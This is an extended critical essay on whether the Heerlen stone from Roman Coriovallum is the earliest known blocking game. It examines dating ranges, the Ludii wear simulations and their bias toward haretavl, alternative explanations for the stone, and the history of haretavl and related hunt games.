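Schädler first questioned this in a 2007 lecture. Nobody had found a record of such a game anywhere in the world, and some of the wheels in the Basilica Julia in Rome are 70 to 120 cm across, which is awkward for lining up three small counters. Florian Heimann then showed that Blümlein's rules do not make a working game, and Claudia-Maria Behling independently reached the same conclusion. The first problem is that the only straight lines on a wheel are its diameters, so every row of three must include the centre and the whole game depends on that one playing site.

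The wheel is not much better as a board for a bear game. Winther tried it and found the result "almost trivial". A wheel has nine playing sites, eight on the rim and one in the centre. A bear in the centre has to leave on its next move, and any hunter can then take the centre and stay there for the rest of the game. This confines the bear to a stretch of rim between the other two hunters, with at most six sites to move around in. At every turn at least one hunter can close in by one site, so the hunters need no more than six moves to trap the bear after it leaves the centre, whatever the bear does.

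People might have played a trivial game anyway, as the Danish boards show. But the wheels have several better explanations, and Schädler thinks different wheels had different purposes.

Behling proposed that the wheels were used for a throwing game like the French franc du carreau. Its players tossed coins or discs at a square divided by lines, and tried to land near the centre without touching a line. Schädler found support for this in a mosaic at the Villa del Casale in Piazza Armerina, Sicily. It shows a boy throwing discs at a circle on the ground crossed by two lines. Four discs lie in the four sections, clear of the lines, and a fifth is at the centre. This is much better evidence than anyone has for a blocking game on a wheel, because it shows a divided circle in use. A throwing game would also explain why some wheels are a metre wide.

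Other wheels seem not to have been for games. One in the market at Philippi, in Greece, has an inscription marking the place of John the butcher, and one on Samos marks the place of a man called Paulos Theodoros. At Ephesus, wheels appear with acclamations and prayers, including a cheer for the Greens, a chariot-racing team. Schädler takes these as symbols of luck or victory, and suggests that wheels on thresholds and in front of doorways were meant to keep evil away. Some wheels may have been Christian. A round alabaster plaque from a villa outside Rome has an eight-spoked wheel above the Greek word for "fish", a common Christian symbol, and the letters of that word can be read in the wheel itself.

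Schädler doesn't include a bear game among these possibilities, despite having proposed one for the Augst plates sixteen years earlier. Pace, Penn and Courts point out in *A guide to recognising carved pavement signs* that even if people did not use a pattern for any game known from texts or pictures, they could have used it for an unknown one. This is true, so nobody can rule out a blocking game on a wheel. But the same argument applies to any other unrecorded game, so it doesn't particularly support blocking. The wheels should not count towards a series of Roman blocking games.

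### Which is older?

Without the wheels, the comparison is mainly between the Heerlen stone and the Augst plates. Crist's team dates the stone to about AD 250–476, arguing that someone reshaped it from older masonry. The plates date from the third century. The ranges overlap only between 250 and 300, so the plates are probably older. If each object were equally likely to come from any year in its range, the chance of the plates being older would be about 94%.

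The chance that the plates are older than the stone depends on the stone's date. It falls to 75% with Éric Piette's range of roughly 200 to 400. With Leiden University's estimate of 1,500 to 1,700 years ago, the ranges don't overlap and the plates are certainly older. These percentages are rough because they assume that every year in a range is equally likely, which nobody knows. If the argument about reshaped masonry is wrong, the stone could date from the founding of Coriovallum and be older than the plates by two centuries or more.

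The wheel at Aphrodisias has a wider date range, 250 to 550, which includes the stone's entire range. By the same rough method, the chance that the stone is older is a little over 60%, too low to establish which came first. The football-like pattern at Didyma cannot be compared until someone finds a way to date it.

If the Augst plates were boards for a bear game, the Heerlen stone is probably not the earliest evidence of a blocking game in Europe, or even in the Roman provinces north of the Alps. Since the dates do little to support the claim, its defenders need to show that the plates are less securely identified as blocking-game boards than the stone is.

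### Matching shapes and measuring wear

Their argument is good, because Schädler and Michaelsen identified the older patterns by comparing their shapes with the boards of modern games, and very different games can share a board. The best example comes from Michaelsen, who reports that people in Taiwan use a pattern identical to the bear board for two war games. In Sz' Kwa, the players take turns placing twenty pieces each, while in Xi Gua Qi each player starts with six pieces on the board. In both, a player captures enemy pieces by cutting them off from every free site.

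If archaeologists found that board without any rules, they could not tell from its shape alone whether its owners had used it for a blocking game or a capturing game. Michaelsen mentions the Taiwanese games to show how far the pattern spread, but they also weaken the link between the pattern and blocking. A version of Xi Gua Qi with an extra circle went on sale in the Netherlands in the late nineteenth century as "the new game Wu-Lu", which shows how easily a pattern can travel.

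The Heerlen stone offers different evidence because Crist's team could also compare its wear with simulated play. Nobody appears to have studied the Augst plates or the graffiti in a similar way. Crist and colleagues note that earlier researchers had suggested that play might wear boards, but had not explored this systematically.

Schädler describes wear on one of the wheels at Ephesus. Somebody seems to have worn two further circles into the marble, around and inside the wheel, by repeatedly moving a blunt object along them. Schädler considers this a possible trace of some procedure or ritual. The wear would be worth examining with the methods used at Heerlen, although counters sliding along the spokes would not be expected to leave circular grooves.

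The advantage of wear is limited because the argument from Heerlen also relies on the rules of modern games, including the same Italian, Greek and Spanish ones. Anyone who doubts that a bear game survived unrecorded for 1,600 years has similar reason to doubt the rules proposed for the Heerlen stone. The wear does, however, provide a test that those rules could have failed.

Unlike the older candidates, the stone has a pattern that matches no other known board. The one at Didyma, for example, looks very like a board that people still use. Matching shapes is a normal and often successful way to identify ancient games. Historians recognised the medieval haretavl boards from Riga and Dublin this way, and those boards are the basis for the statement in Antiquity that blocking games were documented from the Middle Ages. It would be inconsistent to accept shape as proof for a medieval board and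 dismiss it for a Roman one.

However, each of the Roman candidates lacks something that the Riga boards have. Michaelsen found that three of the Riga patterns were exactly the same as a recorded haretavl board, and they share a plank with a board for nine men's morris, so there is little doubt that somebody used the plank for games. The Augst plates are only of a similar type to the bear boards, and they lay near workshops, where a mould would be as likely as a game board. The Didyma pattern is a closer match than the Augst plates but has no secure date.

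Crist and colleagues cite the graffiti to make their interpretation more plausible. They argue that blocking games may have existed for centuries without leaving much trace, so a Roman example would not be very surprising. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to call the stone the earliest. The more weight one gives the graffiti, the more likely it is that Romans played blocking games, and the less likely that the Heerlen stone is the first evidence of them. A reader who rejects the graffiti can still call the stone the earliest, but loses one of the paper's reasons for thinking that such a game existed at the time.

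If all the older identifications are right, the Heerlen stone would still be evidence of a second kind of Roman blocking game, played on a much smaller board. The smaller side has two pieces in all nine configurations that matched the wear on the stone, but only one in the Italian and Greek games.

The Augst plates could be tested in much the same way as the stone. A mould that had held molten metal might show discolouration or residue in its grooves, while a board might have smooth bands beside some of its lines. If there were such bands, researchers could use Ludii to simulate three hunters and a bear on the 21 and 27 playing sites, and check whether the lines used most in play were the most worn. The fragments may be too damaged for this, and sandstone may not wear in the same way as the limestone at Heerlen. But a match would mean that the plates, unlike the Heerlen stone, had both a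 shape like that of a known blocking game and wear that fits its rules.

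## The case for withholding judgement

The arguments for the Heerlen stone rest on the assumptions that people played on it and that its wear is enough to distinguish one kind of game from another. If Crist's team has only the rules wrong, the stone could still be the earliest known blocking game. If the team has the kind of game wrong, the stone is a Roman board for some other kind of game, and if nobody ever played on it, it isn't a game board.

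### Doubts about the rules

Dennis Soemers, one of the paper's authors, gave the mildest warning. He told Maastricht University that Ludii "will always find game rules" for a pattern like the one on the stone, so nobody can be sure that the Romans played in precisely this way.

*Foundations of Digital Archæoludology*, which Soemers and Crist wrote with Schädler and others, states that the project aims to produce a range of plausible rule sets rather than a single correct one. The software should estimate how well each set plays and how authentic it is, and historians should then judge the results. Even for ludus latrunculorum, which Roman writers mention and for which many boards survive, the precise rules are still unknown, and the paper lists six reconstructions published between 1892 and 1999. Researchers are unlikely to establish the rules with more certainty for a stone that no known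 text describes.

Soemers's warning applies to playable rules, which are easy to find. It applies less to rules that would also wear the stone in the right places, because 121 of the 130 configurations failed that test. One can therefore fully accept the warning and still believe that the game was about blocking, but whether one should depends on what else the team tried.

### What the team tested

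Of the 130 configurations, 112 were variants of haretavl. The other 18 covered the alignment games and any blocking games outside the haretavl family.

The search for rules favoured blocking games from the start, because Crist and colleagues waived their limit of twenty playing sites only for them. They could therefore take rules for the stone from gioco dell'orso, a blocking game with at least 21 sites, but not from fox and geese, a hunt game with captures that people usually play on 33.

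Haretavl also allows many choices of pieces, starting positions and playing order, so one family of games grew to 86% of the candidates. This is the right way to find which version of haretavl fits the stone best, but a poor way to find out whether haretavl fits better than something else.

### How much the nine matches prove

All nine matches were blocking games, which sounds decisive until one compares it with chance. Suppose that the kind of game made no difference to the wear, and that nine configurations matched by luck. The first would be a haretavl variant with probability 112/130, the second with probability 111/129, and so on down to the ninth:

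(112/130) × (111/129) × … × (104/122) ≈ 0.25

All nine would come from the haretavl group about a quarter of the time. The chance that all nine are blocking games is therefore at least about 25%, and higher if any of the remaining 18 are also blocking games. The article doesn't break down those 18.

| Alignment games among the 18 | Chance that all nine matches are blocking games |
|---|---|
| 18 | 25% |
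| 12 | 41% |
| 6 | 64% |

This calculation assumes that every configuration was equally likely to match and that the matches were independent. The second assumption is clearly false, because seven of the nine are versions of the same four-against-two game, and if one matches, the others probably will too. Counting the nine as two results, one for four against two and one for three against two, raises the lowest figure from 25% to 74%.

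These percentages measure how likely the unanimous result would be if genre were irrelevant, not how likely the team is to be wrong about the genre. Such a result would not be very surprising. If the team had also tested 112 alignment configurations and still found only the same nine matches, the figure would have been about 0.17%, or one in 600, before any allowance for near-copies.

The failure of the alignment games is weak evidence for the same reason. Nine matches out of 112 is a success rate of 8%. At that rate, the other 18 configurations would be expected to produce only one or two matches, and getting none would not be surprising. Even if all 18 were alignment games, none out of 18 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 15%.

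A better argument against alignment needs no simulation. Board 6, the team's preferred layout, has six straight rows of three sites, all on the edge. The diagonals and the central line join only two sites each and belong to no row. In an alignment game these five lines would only be shortcuts, and it is hard to see why anyone would have cut them.

The central line would be a useful shortcut, as it takes a piece from one end of the board to the other in one move instead of three. Heavy use would have broken the team's rule that the line should carry no more than average traffic, which may be why the alignment games failed. The article doesn't report which criterion they missed. If heavy use of the line was the reason, the failure comes from the shape of the board and would probably recur however many alignment games the team tried. The only other genre in the test would then be one that never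 suited the board.

One comparison does favour Crist's team, because it suggests that crowding alone doesn't explain the wear. Six pieces on ten sites leave little room to move, but the alignment games also had six pieces, three for each player, and they didn't match the wear.

Blocking alone doesn't explain the wear either, because 103 of the 112 haretavl variants failed to reproduce it. Reproducing the wear seems to depend on one side having two pieces and the other three or four.

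### Games that nobody tested

Race games are the easiest of the missing genres to dismiss. Pieces in a race game should wear the whole track fairly evenly, but one diagonal on the stone is much smoother than the rest. The pattern also has no obvious start, finish or direction of travel.

The usual ways of capturing a piece don't suit the stone much better. Jumping over an enemy piece requires three sites in a straight line, and so does trapping it between two others, as players probably did in ludus latrunculorum. Board 6 has such lines only around its edge. In a capture game of this sort, as in an alignment game, the diagonals would serve only as connecting routes.

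Capture by surrounding, as in the Taiwanese game Xi Gua Qi, is a more serious possibility, because it works on any network of lines. Until the first capture, play would look much like a blocking game, with each player trying to shut in the other's pieces while keeping their own free, and the wear might be similar too. By the strict definition, such a game would not be a blocking game, and the stone would then not be evidence of when blocking games began.

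Nobody has found a game like this in Roman Europe, but before 2026 one could have said roughly the same about haretavl. The search also left out games from North Africa and western Asia, although much of both regions belonged to the Roman Empire.

Another objection is that the stone may have been used for a game of which no record survives. Crist and colleagues accept that other games or variations could produce the same wear. No study can test every game that people might once have played, so this objection would count against almost any reconstruction and is too general to be worth much on its own. The lack of capture games in the simulations is different, because someone could correct it in an afternoon by adding a capture rule.

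The public archive of the simulated play has the software for such a test. (Its description gives the museum number as 04422, presumably a slip for 04433. It also calls the stone "a potential Roman game board", which is more careful than most of the press coverage.)

The archived data would also allow a simple control. Researchers could place the smooth band somewhere else, such as beside a short side or along the central line, rewrite the criteria to suit, and see whether some haretavl variants still matched. If they did, almost any wear could be matched to a blocking game, given 112 variants to choose from. The case for blocking would be much stronger if the variants matched only the actual wear.

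### A mason's doodle

Ulrich Schädler, who proposed the bear game at Augst, doubts that the stone was a game board. In *Archaeologists decode rules of an ancient Roman board game*, a New York Times story carried by The Business Times, he also questions whether it is a genuine Roman relic. Boards for ludus latrunculorum are typically crude scratches, while the lines on the Heerlen stone are straight-edged and don't form a coherent design. Schädler regards the game as a modern projection, and says he could invent a game for any geometrical pattern that somebody drew. In his view, the lines are more likely a bored stonemason's doodle.

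That is close to what Soemers said about Ludii, but Schädler draws a much larger conclusion from it. Blümlein's rules for round merels are a good precedent. A rule sheet from the University of Fribourg still includes them, with a note that the game probably never existed.

The Heerlen rules produce a working game, which Blümlein's did not. A doodle would account for the lines on the stone, but not for the smooth band that follows one of them at the distance expected from a Roman counter. Smithsonian magazine reports that Crist also doubted the museum's label until the wear became visible from a particular angle. To explain that wear, Schädler would need to add something to the doodle, such as later rubbing. One person could also have doodled on the stone and another played on it afterwards, in which case both accounts would be right.

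Schädler's doubt about the Roman date is harder to answer, since nothing directly dates the lines or the wear. Someone had outlined the lines in pencil before conservators cleaned the stone, so people certainly handled it in modern times. A little modern handling would hardly level the grains along one diagonal, but the wear could date from any century when the stone was above ground.

Another specialist, Cameron Browne, has also disagreed with the museum, as Schädler has. Before the study appeared, Maastricht University's *Is this stone in the Thermenmuseum Heerlen the oldest board game* asked whether the object was a board game at all, and reported that Browne had "a different theory" from the museum's, without saying what it was. Browne later co-authored the study, so the evidence or the discussion presumably changed that view.

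### Other uses for the stone

Crist and colleagues considered several uses in building before they turned to the wear. Romans cut architectural drawings into stone, as on a pavement at Baalbek in Lebanon, but on a much larger scale, and the Heerlen lines don't resemble any plan. The bevelled oval would not have joined up with a neighbouring paving slab. The lines are also less accurate than masons' geometrical guidelines, which could be accurate to the millimetre. Craftsmen who made decorative floors and walls from shaped pieces of stone usually sawed the block into thin sheets before shaping them, and this block, at 71 mm thick, had not been sawn into sheets.

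The wear on the stone ruled out grinding food or pigment, but the paper lists three explanations that the wear did not rule out. Karen Jeneson's remark that the team had found no alternative explanation is therefore a stronger claim than the paper she co-wrote supports.

Erased guidelines are the most plausible of these. A mason who wanted to remove the lines would have rubbed along them with something harder than the limestone. That would lower the surface around them and level the grains, as the scans and the microscope show, and one diagonal would be the smoothest if the mason started there and then gave up. Luk van Goor, the conservator, argues that the neatly finished edges indicate a final product, but a mason might well finish the edges before removing the guidelines. A stronger objection is that the team found no scratches in the smooth band. Rubbing hard enough to remove a cut line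 would probably leave some, unless the abrasive was very fine. One would also have to explain what the lines were guiding on a surface that somebody had already smoothed for display.

The stone could also have been a tool, with lines to show a craftsman where to place an object and rub it down. This would explain both the lines and the wear. But nobody has documented such a tool, and the researchers who studied the stone call the idea purely speculative. By contrast, the Romans are known to have made large numbers of game boards.

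Damage after burial is the weakest of the three explanations. Soil or water can wear limestone, but that wear would follow the lines only by coincidence.

One feature of the stone counts against its use as a game board. Some lines run so close to the edge, especially at the corners, that a counter might not have had room. Crist and colleagues placed Roman counters on these points and found that the counters do rest on the surface. They add that the stone might have been set into a table, which would have given the counters more room, but they have no evidence of one.

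On balance, a game is the best explanation. It accounts for the lines, the shaping and the wear together, and needs only counters of a kind that people at Coriovallum owned. But erased guidelines are a real alternative, which an experiment could test. Someone could cut the same lines into two pieces of Norroy limestone, rub the lines on one and slide glass counters over the other for some weeks, then compare both with the original stone under a microscope.

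### The trouble with a single stone

Archaeologists usually recognise a game board because they have seen the pattern before. Three men's morris, for example, is played on a grid of nine points. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Roman Small Merels* lists a board that Crist saw scratched into the pavement of the forum at Kourion, in Cyprus, and another from the Roman fort at Corbridge in northern England, dated to AD 139–163. The sites are some 3,500 km apart. One mason might doodle such a grid, but people at opposite ends of an empire are unlikely to keep drawing it by chance. Repetition also shows which lines belong to the design and which are slips. Nobody can be sure which lines on the Coriovallum stone belong to the design, so the team had to test six possible boards.

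Crist and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the risk of misidentifying a one-off object is great. They answer that people only occasionally made a lasting board for a local game, so isolated examples are to be expected. Crist replied similarly to Schädler in The Business Times, describing the game as a lost local tradition from the edge of the empire, which Roman writers had overlooked.

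This explains why a real game could leave a single board, but it gives no reason to think that this stone is such a board, because a pattern that was never a game would also turn up only once. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The more local the tradition, the less reason there is to reconstruct it from rules recorded in Scandinavia some 1,500 years later. If the game instead belonged to a widespread family, those rules are a fair guide, but the lack of a second board is harder to explain.

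A second board with the same pattern would strengthen the claim more than further simulations would, particularly if it came from a dated layer. Such a board may already be in a museum store. Véronique Dasen, who called the study "groundbreaking" in Science News, thinks its technique could help with other lost games.

It would make sense to first try the technique on a game whose rules are known. Researchers could take a worn board for three men's morris, run the same simulations, and see whether alignment games match the wear best when the person comparing them hasn't been told what the game is. A portable board would be best, because foot traffic has also worn boards cut into pavement, such as those at Kourion. The article reports no trial of this kind, so nobody yet knows how often the method gives the right answer.

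### Letting people invent the rules

Another way to avoid the narrow candidate set is to give people a board and no rules. Tsilogiannis, Konstantakis and Vosinakis (2026) tried this with ludus latrunculorum in *Experimental interpretation of ancient games through playtesting*. They chose that game because historians know enough about it to check the results.

The researchers made clay boards of 6 × 7 and 10 × 9 squares and ran sessions of two to four hours with three groups of four people, mostly design students. Each group heard a short historical scenario and split into pairs. Each pair had a board and 16 pieces of each colour, and had to agree on a game. Then one player from each table changed places, so that somebody had to teach the game to a newcomer, and the rules could change again. They rated every version for how complete and teachable it was, and for how well it matched what historians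 believe about the real game.

One encouraging result came from two students who found the equipment before the study had officially begun and started to play. They changed their rules five times. After about seven minutes they argued over an unclear rule, and settled on a rule that lets two pieces together capture a single enemy piece. Historians usually associate that kind of capture with ludus latrunculorum.

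Other results are a reason for caution about recommending a reconstruction because it plays well. In one series the game became clearer with each new player, but by the fourth version it had a story about capital cities supplying their armies and was less like what historians think the Romans played. A polished game can therefore be further from the original than a rough one. Players also borrowed from games they knew. One pair thought the larger board looked like a checkerboard, so they added promotion for pieces that reached the far side.

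The equipment also had a strong influence. The researchers had included a special piece, the "Dux", before learning that scholars have recently questioned whether it was ever part of the game. Many players treated it as the key to winning. Nobody knows what pieces were used with the Heerlen stone, so an experiment on it would have to vary their number and kind.

In the second version of the supply game, a pair playing a game with captures wanted a better climax, so they invented a rule that a player with no moves left, or no pieces left to place, should lose. Losing for lack of a move is evidently an easy rule to think of, so people in Roman Heerlen could have thought of it without any tradition of blocking games. They could equally have used it as one rule among several.

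Tsilogiannis and colleagues don't claim that their method recovers real ancient rules, and modern students can't stand in for the people of Coriovallum. But the method could supply candidate games that nobody chose for their resemblance to haretavl, which is what the Heerlen study most lacks. Groups could invent games on copies of the stone while a camera recorded how often they used each line, and Ludii could then play the same games thousands of times. If the capture games among them also concentrated movement on one diagonal and rarely used the central line, the wear would no longer favour blocking.

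## How close the reconstructed game is to haretavl

Éric Piette, the second author of the Heerlen study, was struck by how well the stone's pattern and possible rules match Scandinavian games, according to *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1.800-year-old Roman board game*. Most of the configurations that the team simulated were variants of haretavl, the main one of these games, so the reconstruction draws more on haretavl than on any other recorded game. The moves and the aim are much the same, but the board and the number of pieces differ.

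### The common board and the local ones

Michaelsen collected records of haretavl on boards with from nine to 29 playing sites. The most widespread board has 11, and people used it on the Danish island of Funen and in Norway, Sweden and France. It is a square with its diagonals and midlines drawn in, plus a triangle at each end.

```
         b3 ---- c3 ---- d3
       / |   \   |   /   | \
     /   |     \ | /     |   \
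   a2 -- b2 ---- c2 ---- d2 -- e2
     \   |     / | \     |   /
       \ |   /   |   \   | /
         b1 ---- c1 ---- d1
```

Eight lines lead out of the centre, c2. Most of the other sites have four, but a2, e2, c1 and c3 have three, so three hounds can trap a hare only at those four sites. This helps to explain a puzzling record from Birkholm, a small island south of Funen, where people drew the board as a stylised map of the island. According to the record, the hounds could catch the hare in four places, yet the diagram shows a board with nine sites. Michaelsen thinks the description makes better sense on the eleven-site board, and the four trapping sites on that board support his view.

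The nine-site board is a hexagon divided into triangles, and the hounds have to drive the hare into one of its pointed ends. According to a dialect dictionary compiled around 1856, people on Bornholm usually chalked this board on a table and played with nutshells, so a game like that would leave nothing for archaeologists to find.

Some of the larger boards have four hounds instead of the usual three. Players in Thy used four on a board with 21 sites, and players near Horsens used four on a cross-shaped board with 29. Vendsyssel, at the northern tip of the country, had a board with 12 sites, and Ørsted on Funen had a round one with 13. Other people used an ordinary draughtboard, with four hounds against one hare.

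### Whether the hounds may retreat

The hare and the hounds all move one step along a line to an empty site, and there are no captures. Most of the sources don't mention whether the hounds may move backwards. Michaelsen found a ban on retreating in only two Nordic sources, the description from Thy and the Danish boys' book of 1862. The boys' book has an English source and may therefore describe English practice. More places could have had the ban, because people who write down a game from memory leave things out. Michaelsen assumes that the hounds at Horsens could not retreat either, although this is not in the surviving rules.

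If the hounds cannot turn round, the hare wins by getting behind them. Without this ban, it can only delay being caught.

The effect is clearest on the Vendsyssel board. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Hund efter Hare (Vendsyssel)* describes it as three diamonds in a row, joined by long horizontal lines. The hounds start on the outer corners of one end diamond, and the hare starts in its middle. The hare moves first. Only the two extreme ends have as few as three lines, so the hounds can win only there. Niels Uggerby (born 1898), who supplied the description, said the hounds could catch the hare at either end. Taken literally, this means the hounds could turn back.

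Mats Winther tried the game on a computer, both with and without letting the hounds retreat. The hounds win trivially if they may retreat, and the hare has too easy a time if they may only advance, so neither rule makes this a good game. In Thy, the four hounds have too great an advantage even though they cannot retreat.

The round board from Ørsted has the opposite fault. A circle around the square adds four sites, the only ones where three hounds can trap the hare, and Michaelsen reports that in practice they never do. Yet Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Hyvn ætter Hare* gives a description, going back to about 1860, that is one of the fullest for any haretavl game. The hare goes onto the board first and moves once for every hound that enters. When the hounds have trapped it, the players swap roles. The original description included a drawing of a trapped hare. Either the Ørsted players made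 mistakes when moving the hare, or somebody remembered the board wrongly.

In Ludus Coriovalli every piece may move in any direction, and the larger side seems to need this freedom. In the eight-move round described earlier, it wins by moving a piece back from the far edge to a midpoint, which the rule from Thy would forbid. The reconstruction is therefore closer to the versions of haretavl in which the hounds can move backwards.

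### What each record of haretavl proves

The evidence gets thinner the further back it goes, and the rules disappear long before the boards do.

| Date | Evidence | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| About 1860, written down later | Recollections from Lild and Ørsted | Name and aim at Lild; name, board and rules at Ørsted |
| 1853 | *Spillebog for Børn*, a Danish book of children's games | Name, eleven-site board and a short description |
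| 1802 | Dictionary of the Danish Academy of Sciences | Name, unequal sides and aim |
| About 1700 | Matthias Moth's unpublished Danish dictionary | Possibly the name |
| About 1300 | Oak plank from Riga | Board shape |
| Tenth or eleventh century | Object from Dublin | Board shape |

The recollections show that ordinary people played the game. In Lild, in northern Jutland, people played haretavl and other games just before Christmas. C. M. C. Kvolsgaard, who described this in 1891, wrote that three hares chase one dog, which may be a mistake.

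The oldest certain mention of haretavl in Danish is in the dictionary of 1802, which defines it as a game in which one player has a single piece and the other has several and tries to "bind" it. This is good evidence for the aim of the game, but it doesn't establish that there were no captures, because Kvolsgaard uses the same verb for what eighteen geese do to a fox in a game where the fox could almost certainly capture them. Moth's dictionary has only the word *harespil*, "hare game". Michaelsen thinks this may well be the same game, but the name could refer to almost any game with a hare in it.

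Crist and colleagues write that dictionary references trace this type of game to the eighteenth century in Denmark. Based on Michaelsen's 2009 evidence, this is slightly overstated, because the certain entry dates from shortly after that century and the earlier one is uncertain.

The Riga plank is much older. Excavators found it in the 1970s on the cellar floor of a stone house. Pottery suggests that German craftsmen or merchants had lived there. The plank is 47 cm long and 17 cm wide, with six patterns cut into its two sides. One is a board for nine men's morris and another is for three men's morris. Three identical ones have eleven sites each, and the last has fourteen.

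Crist and colleagues date the plank to the fourteenth century, while according to the summary of Michaelsen's article, people played haretavl in Riga in the thirteenth. The dates differ only by rounding, since Andris Caune, the Latvian archaeologist who published the plank, dated it to the end of the thirteenth century or the beginning of the fourteenth.

In 1993 Caune, who did not recognise haretavl, suggested that the four unfamiliar patterns were local versions of three men's morris. Michaelsen pointed out the three exact matches with haretavl to him in 2000. The fourteen-site pattern is a less clear case. In *Hare games*, Winther tried a second Riga pattern besides the eleven-site one but could not make a proper game of it, because either the hounds won trivially or the hare won.

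Of the boards that have been linked to haretavl, the one from Dublin is the oldest and has the least published argument for the link. Michaelsen's 2009 survey does not include it. Crist and colleagues cite Sperr's 2005 thesis, *Gaming Artefacts of the Viking Homelands and Northwest Expansion*, which is mainly about the Viking game of tafl. Sperr illustrates a stone gaming board from Fishamble Street in Dublin and, in a separate picture, an incision on its reverse. This is presumably the object Crist and colleagues mean, since they describe a haretavl board and a nine men's morris board on the same artefact.

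The medieval objects therefore show that the board existed, but the rules come from books and memories from at least five centuries later. The medieval boards have exactly the same shape as the board in those later sources, so it is reasonable to connect them with the rules, as long as people did not use the same board for something else.

### A hare game that may be three in a row

The equal-sided jänes soppi (roughly "the hare into the corner") that Crist and colleagues drew on is a variant of an Estonian game. The ordinary version, described in Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Jänes Soppi*, has three hounds against one hare, so it appears to be haretavl under an Estonian name. Players whittled the pieces from a stick, giving the hounds pointed ends for teeth and the hare a notch for its split lip. They could start with the pieces in any arrangement.

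Both versions come from Kärla, on the island of Saaremaa, and their source is A. Kalamees's 1973 collection of Estonian folk games. The board has eleven sites in the same arrangement as the common haretavl board. In the database's description, it has no diagonals inside the square, and the board in the Danish boys' book of 1862 has none either. Without diagonals, three hounds can trap the hare at eight sites instead of four.

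In the equal-sided variant, one player has three hares and the other has three hounds. According to Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Jänes Soppi (Symmetrical)*, the first player to leave the other without a move wins. But the entry also quotes Kalamees's Estonian text, in which both players instead try to set their sticks in a row (*ritta seada*) while hindering each other. Estonian descriptions of ordinary three-in-a-row games use the same expression. The plain reading is that this is an alignment game and that the blocking rule came in when somebody turned the text into rules for the database.

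The database's version has some support from Hornborg, near Horsens, where people said that the fox was caught when the three hounds stood in a row. The hounds stand that way when they have trapped it at the tip of the board. Kalamees or an informant could have had such a row in mind, but that doesn't explain why the player with the hares would also try to make one.

The mistake, if it is one, does not affect the nine matches at Heerlen, which all have unequal sides. It matters more for the medieval boards. If players on Saaremaa used the haretavl board for three in a row, Caune's first idea about the Riga plank was plausible, since Riga is nearby. Blocking still seems the better explanation, because the plank already has a normal board for three men's morris and its owners probably would not have needed three more with extra tips. However, no rules from the time confirm this reading of the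 shape.

### The "new" military game

In the 1880s players in Paris took up the eleven-site game as a novelty. The mathematician Édouard Lucas described it in the magazine *La Nature* in 1887 as the "military game", popular with officers and at the Café de la Régence. Lucas credited the game to Louis Dyen, a retired sub-lieutenant (Piette, Rougetet and colleagues, 2021, *A Ludii analysis of the French Military Game*). In 1886 an officers' journal had recommended it for teaching how three cavalry brigades might work together against an army corps.

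Dyen sold the game with a leaflet that offered prizes to anyone who could beat its inventor in a certain number of games. Lucas noted that a games columnist, Martin Gall, credited a different inventor, Constant Roy. Michaelsen thinks both supposed inventors must have known haretavl already, since the Danish children's book had printed the same board more than thirty years earlier. Neither Lucas nor Gall noticed the connection. The episode is a reason for caution about first records, because a game that people had played for generations in one part of Europe could pass for an invention in another.

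Under Lucas's rules, the three pursuers start at one end with the single piece in front of them. The single piece moves first and can go in any direction, while the pursuers can only move forward or sideways. The pursuers win if they trap the single piece and lose if it gets past them.

The Dutch mathematician Fred Schuh analysed a version that is harder for the pursuers in 1943. The player with the single piece chose its starting site, the pursuers could win only by trapping it at the far tip, and a position that occurred three times counted as a win for the single piece. Schuh found that the pursuers still win with perfect play. They can therefore win Lucas's version too, because its rules are easier for them and its starting position is one that Schuh's version allows.

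Winning still takes precision. Winther advises the hounds' player to form a V around the hare, timed so that the hare has to move next. On the board above, with the hounds advancing from left to right, the hounds could be on c2, d1 and d3 and the hare on d2. The hare can only move to e2. The hound on c2 then moves to d2, and the hare is stuck behind a row of three hounds. If the hounds have to move first instead, they lose, because each of their moves opens a way past them.

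This kind of zugzwang also decides Ludus Coriovalli, so the reconstructed game's strategy is close to that of haretavl. Schuh showed a simplified eight-site version of the military game to Max Euwe, a former world chess champion, who needed 15 to 20 minutes to work out the pursuers' correct moves without a board. Euwe recommended it to beginners as a lesson in "opposition", the chess term for forcing the other king to give way.

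### The four games side by side

| | Ludus Coriovalli | Haretavl | Gioco dell'orso | Jänes soppi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 10 sites on the preferred board | Usually 9 or 11 sites, up to 29 | 21 sites on the round board | 11 sites |
| Pieces | 4 against 2 | Usually 3 against 1, sometimes 4 against 1 | 3 against 1 | 3 against 1; variant with 3 against 3 |
| May the larger side retreat? | Yes | Two Nordic sources forbid it; most don't mention it | Yes | No ban mentioned |
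| Ending | Both pieces of the smaller side are shut in | The hare is shut in, or gets past hounds that cannot retreat | The bear is shut in | The hare is shut in; in the variant, a block or three in a row |
| After a round | Players swap roles and compare the number of moves | Players swap roles at Ørsted | Players swap roles and compare how long they lasted | Not recorded |
| Date of evidence | Stone probably c. AD 250–476; rules reconstructed in 2026 | Boards from the tenth or eleventh century; board with rules from 1853 | Rules from the twentieth century | Published in 1973 |

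Ludus Coriovalli's scoring and free movement come from the same tradition as the Italian game, but its small board is more like haretavl's. None of the other games has the same number of pieces.

### The second quarry

The reconstructed game has four pursuers, as did the games played in Thy and near Horsens, but it has two pieces on the smaller side. Every haretavl game in Michaelsen's survey has a single quarry, as do the dictionary definition of 1802 and the class of "asymmetric blockade games" to which Michaelsen assigns haretavl. Crist and colleagues also simulated three against one, but no version of it was among the nine matches. Nobody has recorded the game that best fits the stone. The team arrived at it by changing the number of pieces in a recorded game.

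Some recorded games do have two quarries, but they also have captures. In the siege game, which was popular in Germany and France from the early nineteenth century, 24 attackers try to occupy a fortress of nine sites held by two defenders. According to a description of the rules on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and AI models, the attackers also win if they leave the defenders without a move. But the defenders can capture attackers by jumping over them, and they win once too few attackers are left to fill the fortress. In 1879 Henri Issanchou launched a version in Paris with two foxes and twenty hens, again as a completely new game, in which the hens could win by occupying the henhouse or shutting in the foxes.

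Lucas also described the horseshoe, a game without captures in which a player loses when their two pieces are blocked. IREMI de La Réunion, a mathematics teaching institute, reproduces the rules. The board is three-quarters of a circle with two diameters, and its sites connect in the same way as those of Pong Hau K'i. The rules are also the same, except that the players first place their pieces one at a time. The game ends in the same way as a round of Ludus Coriovalli, but its sides are equal.

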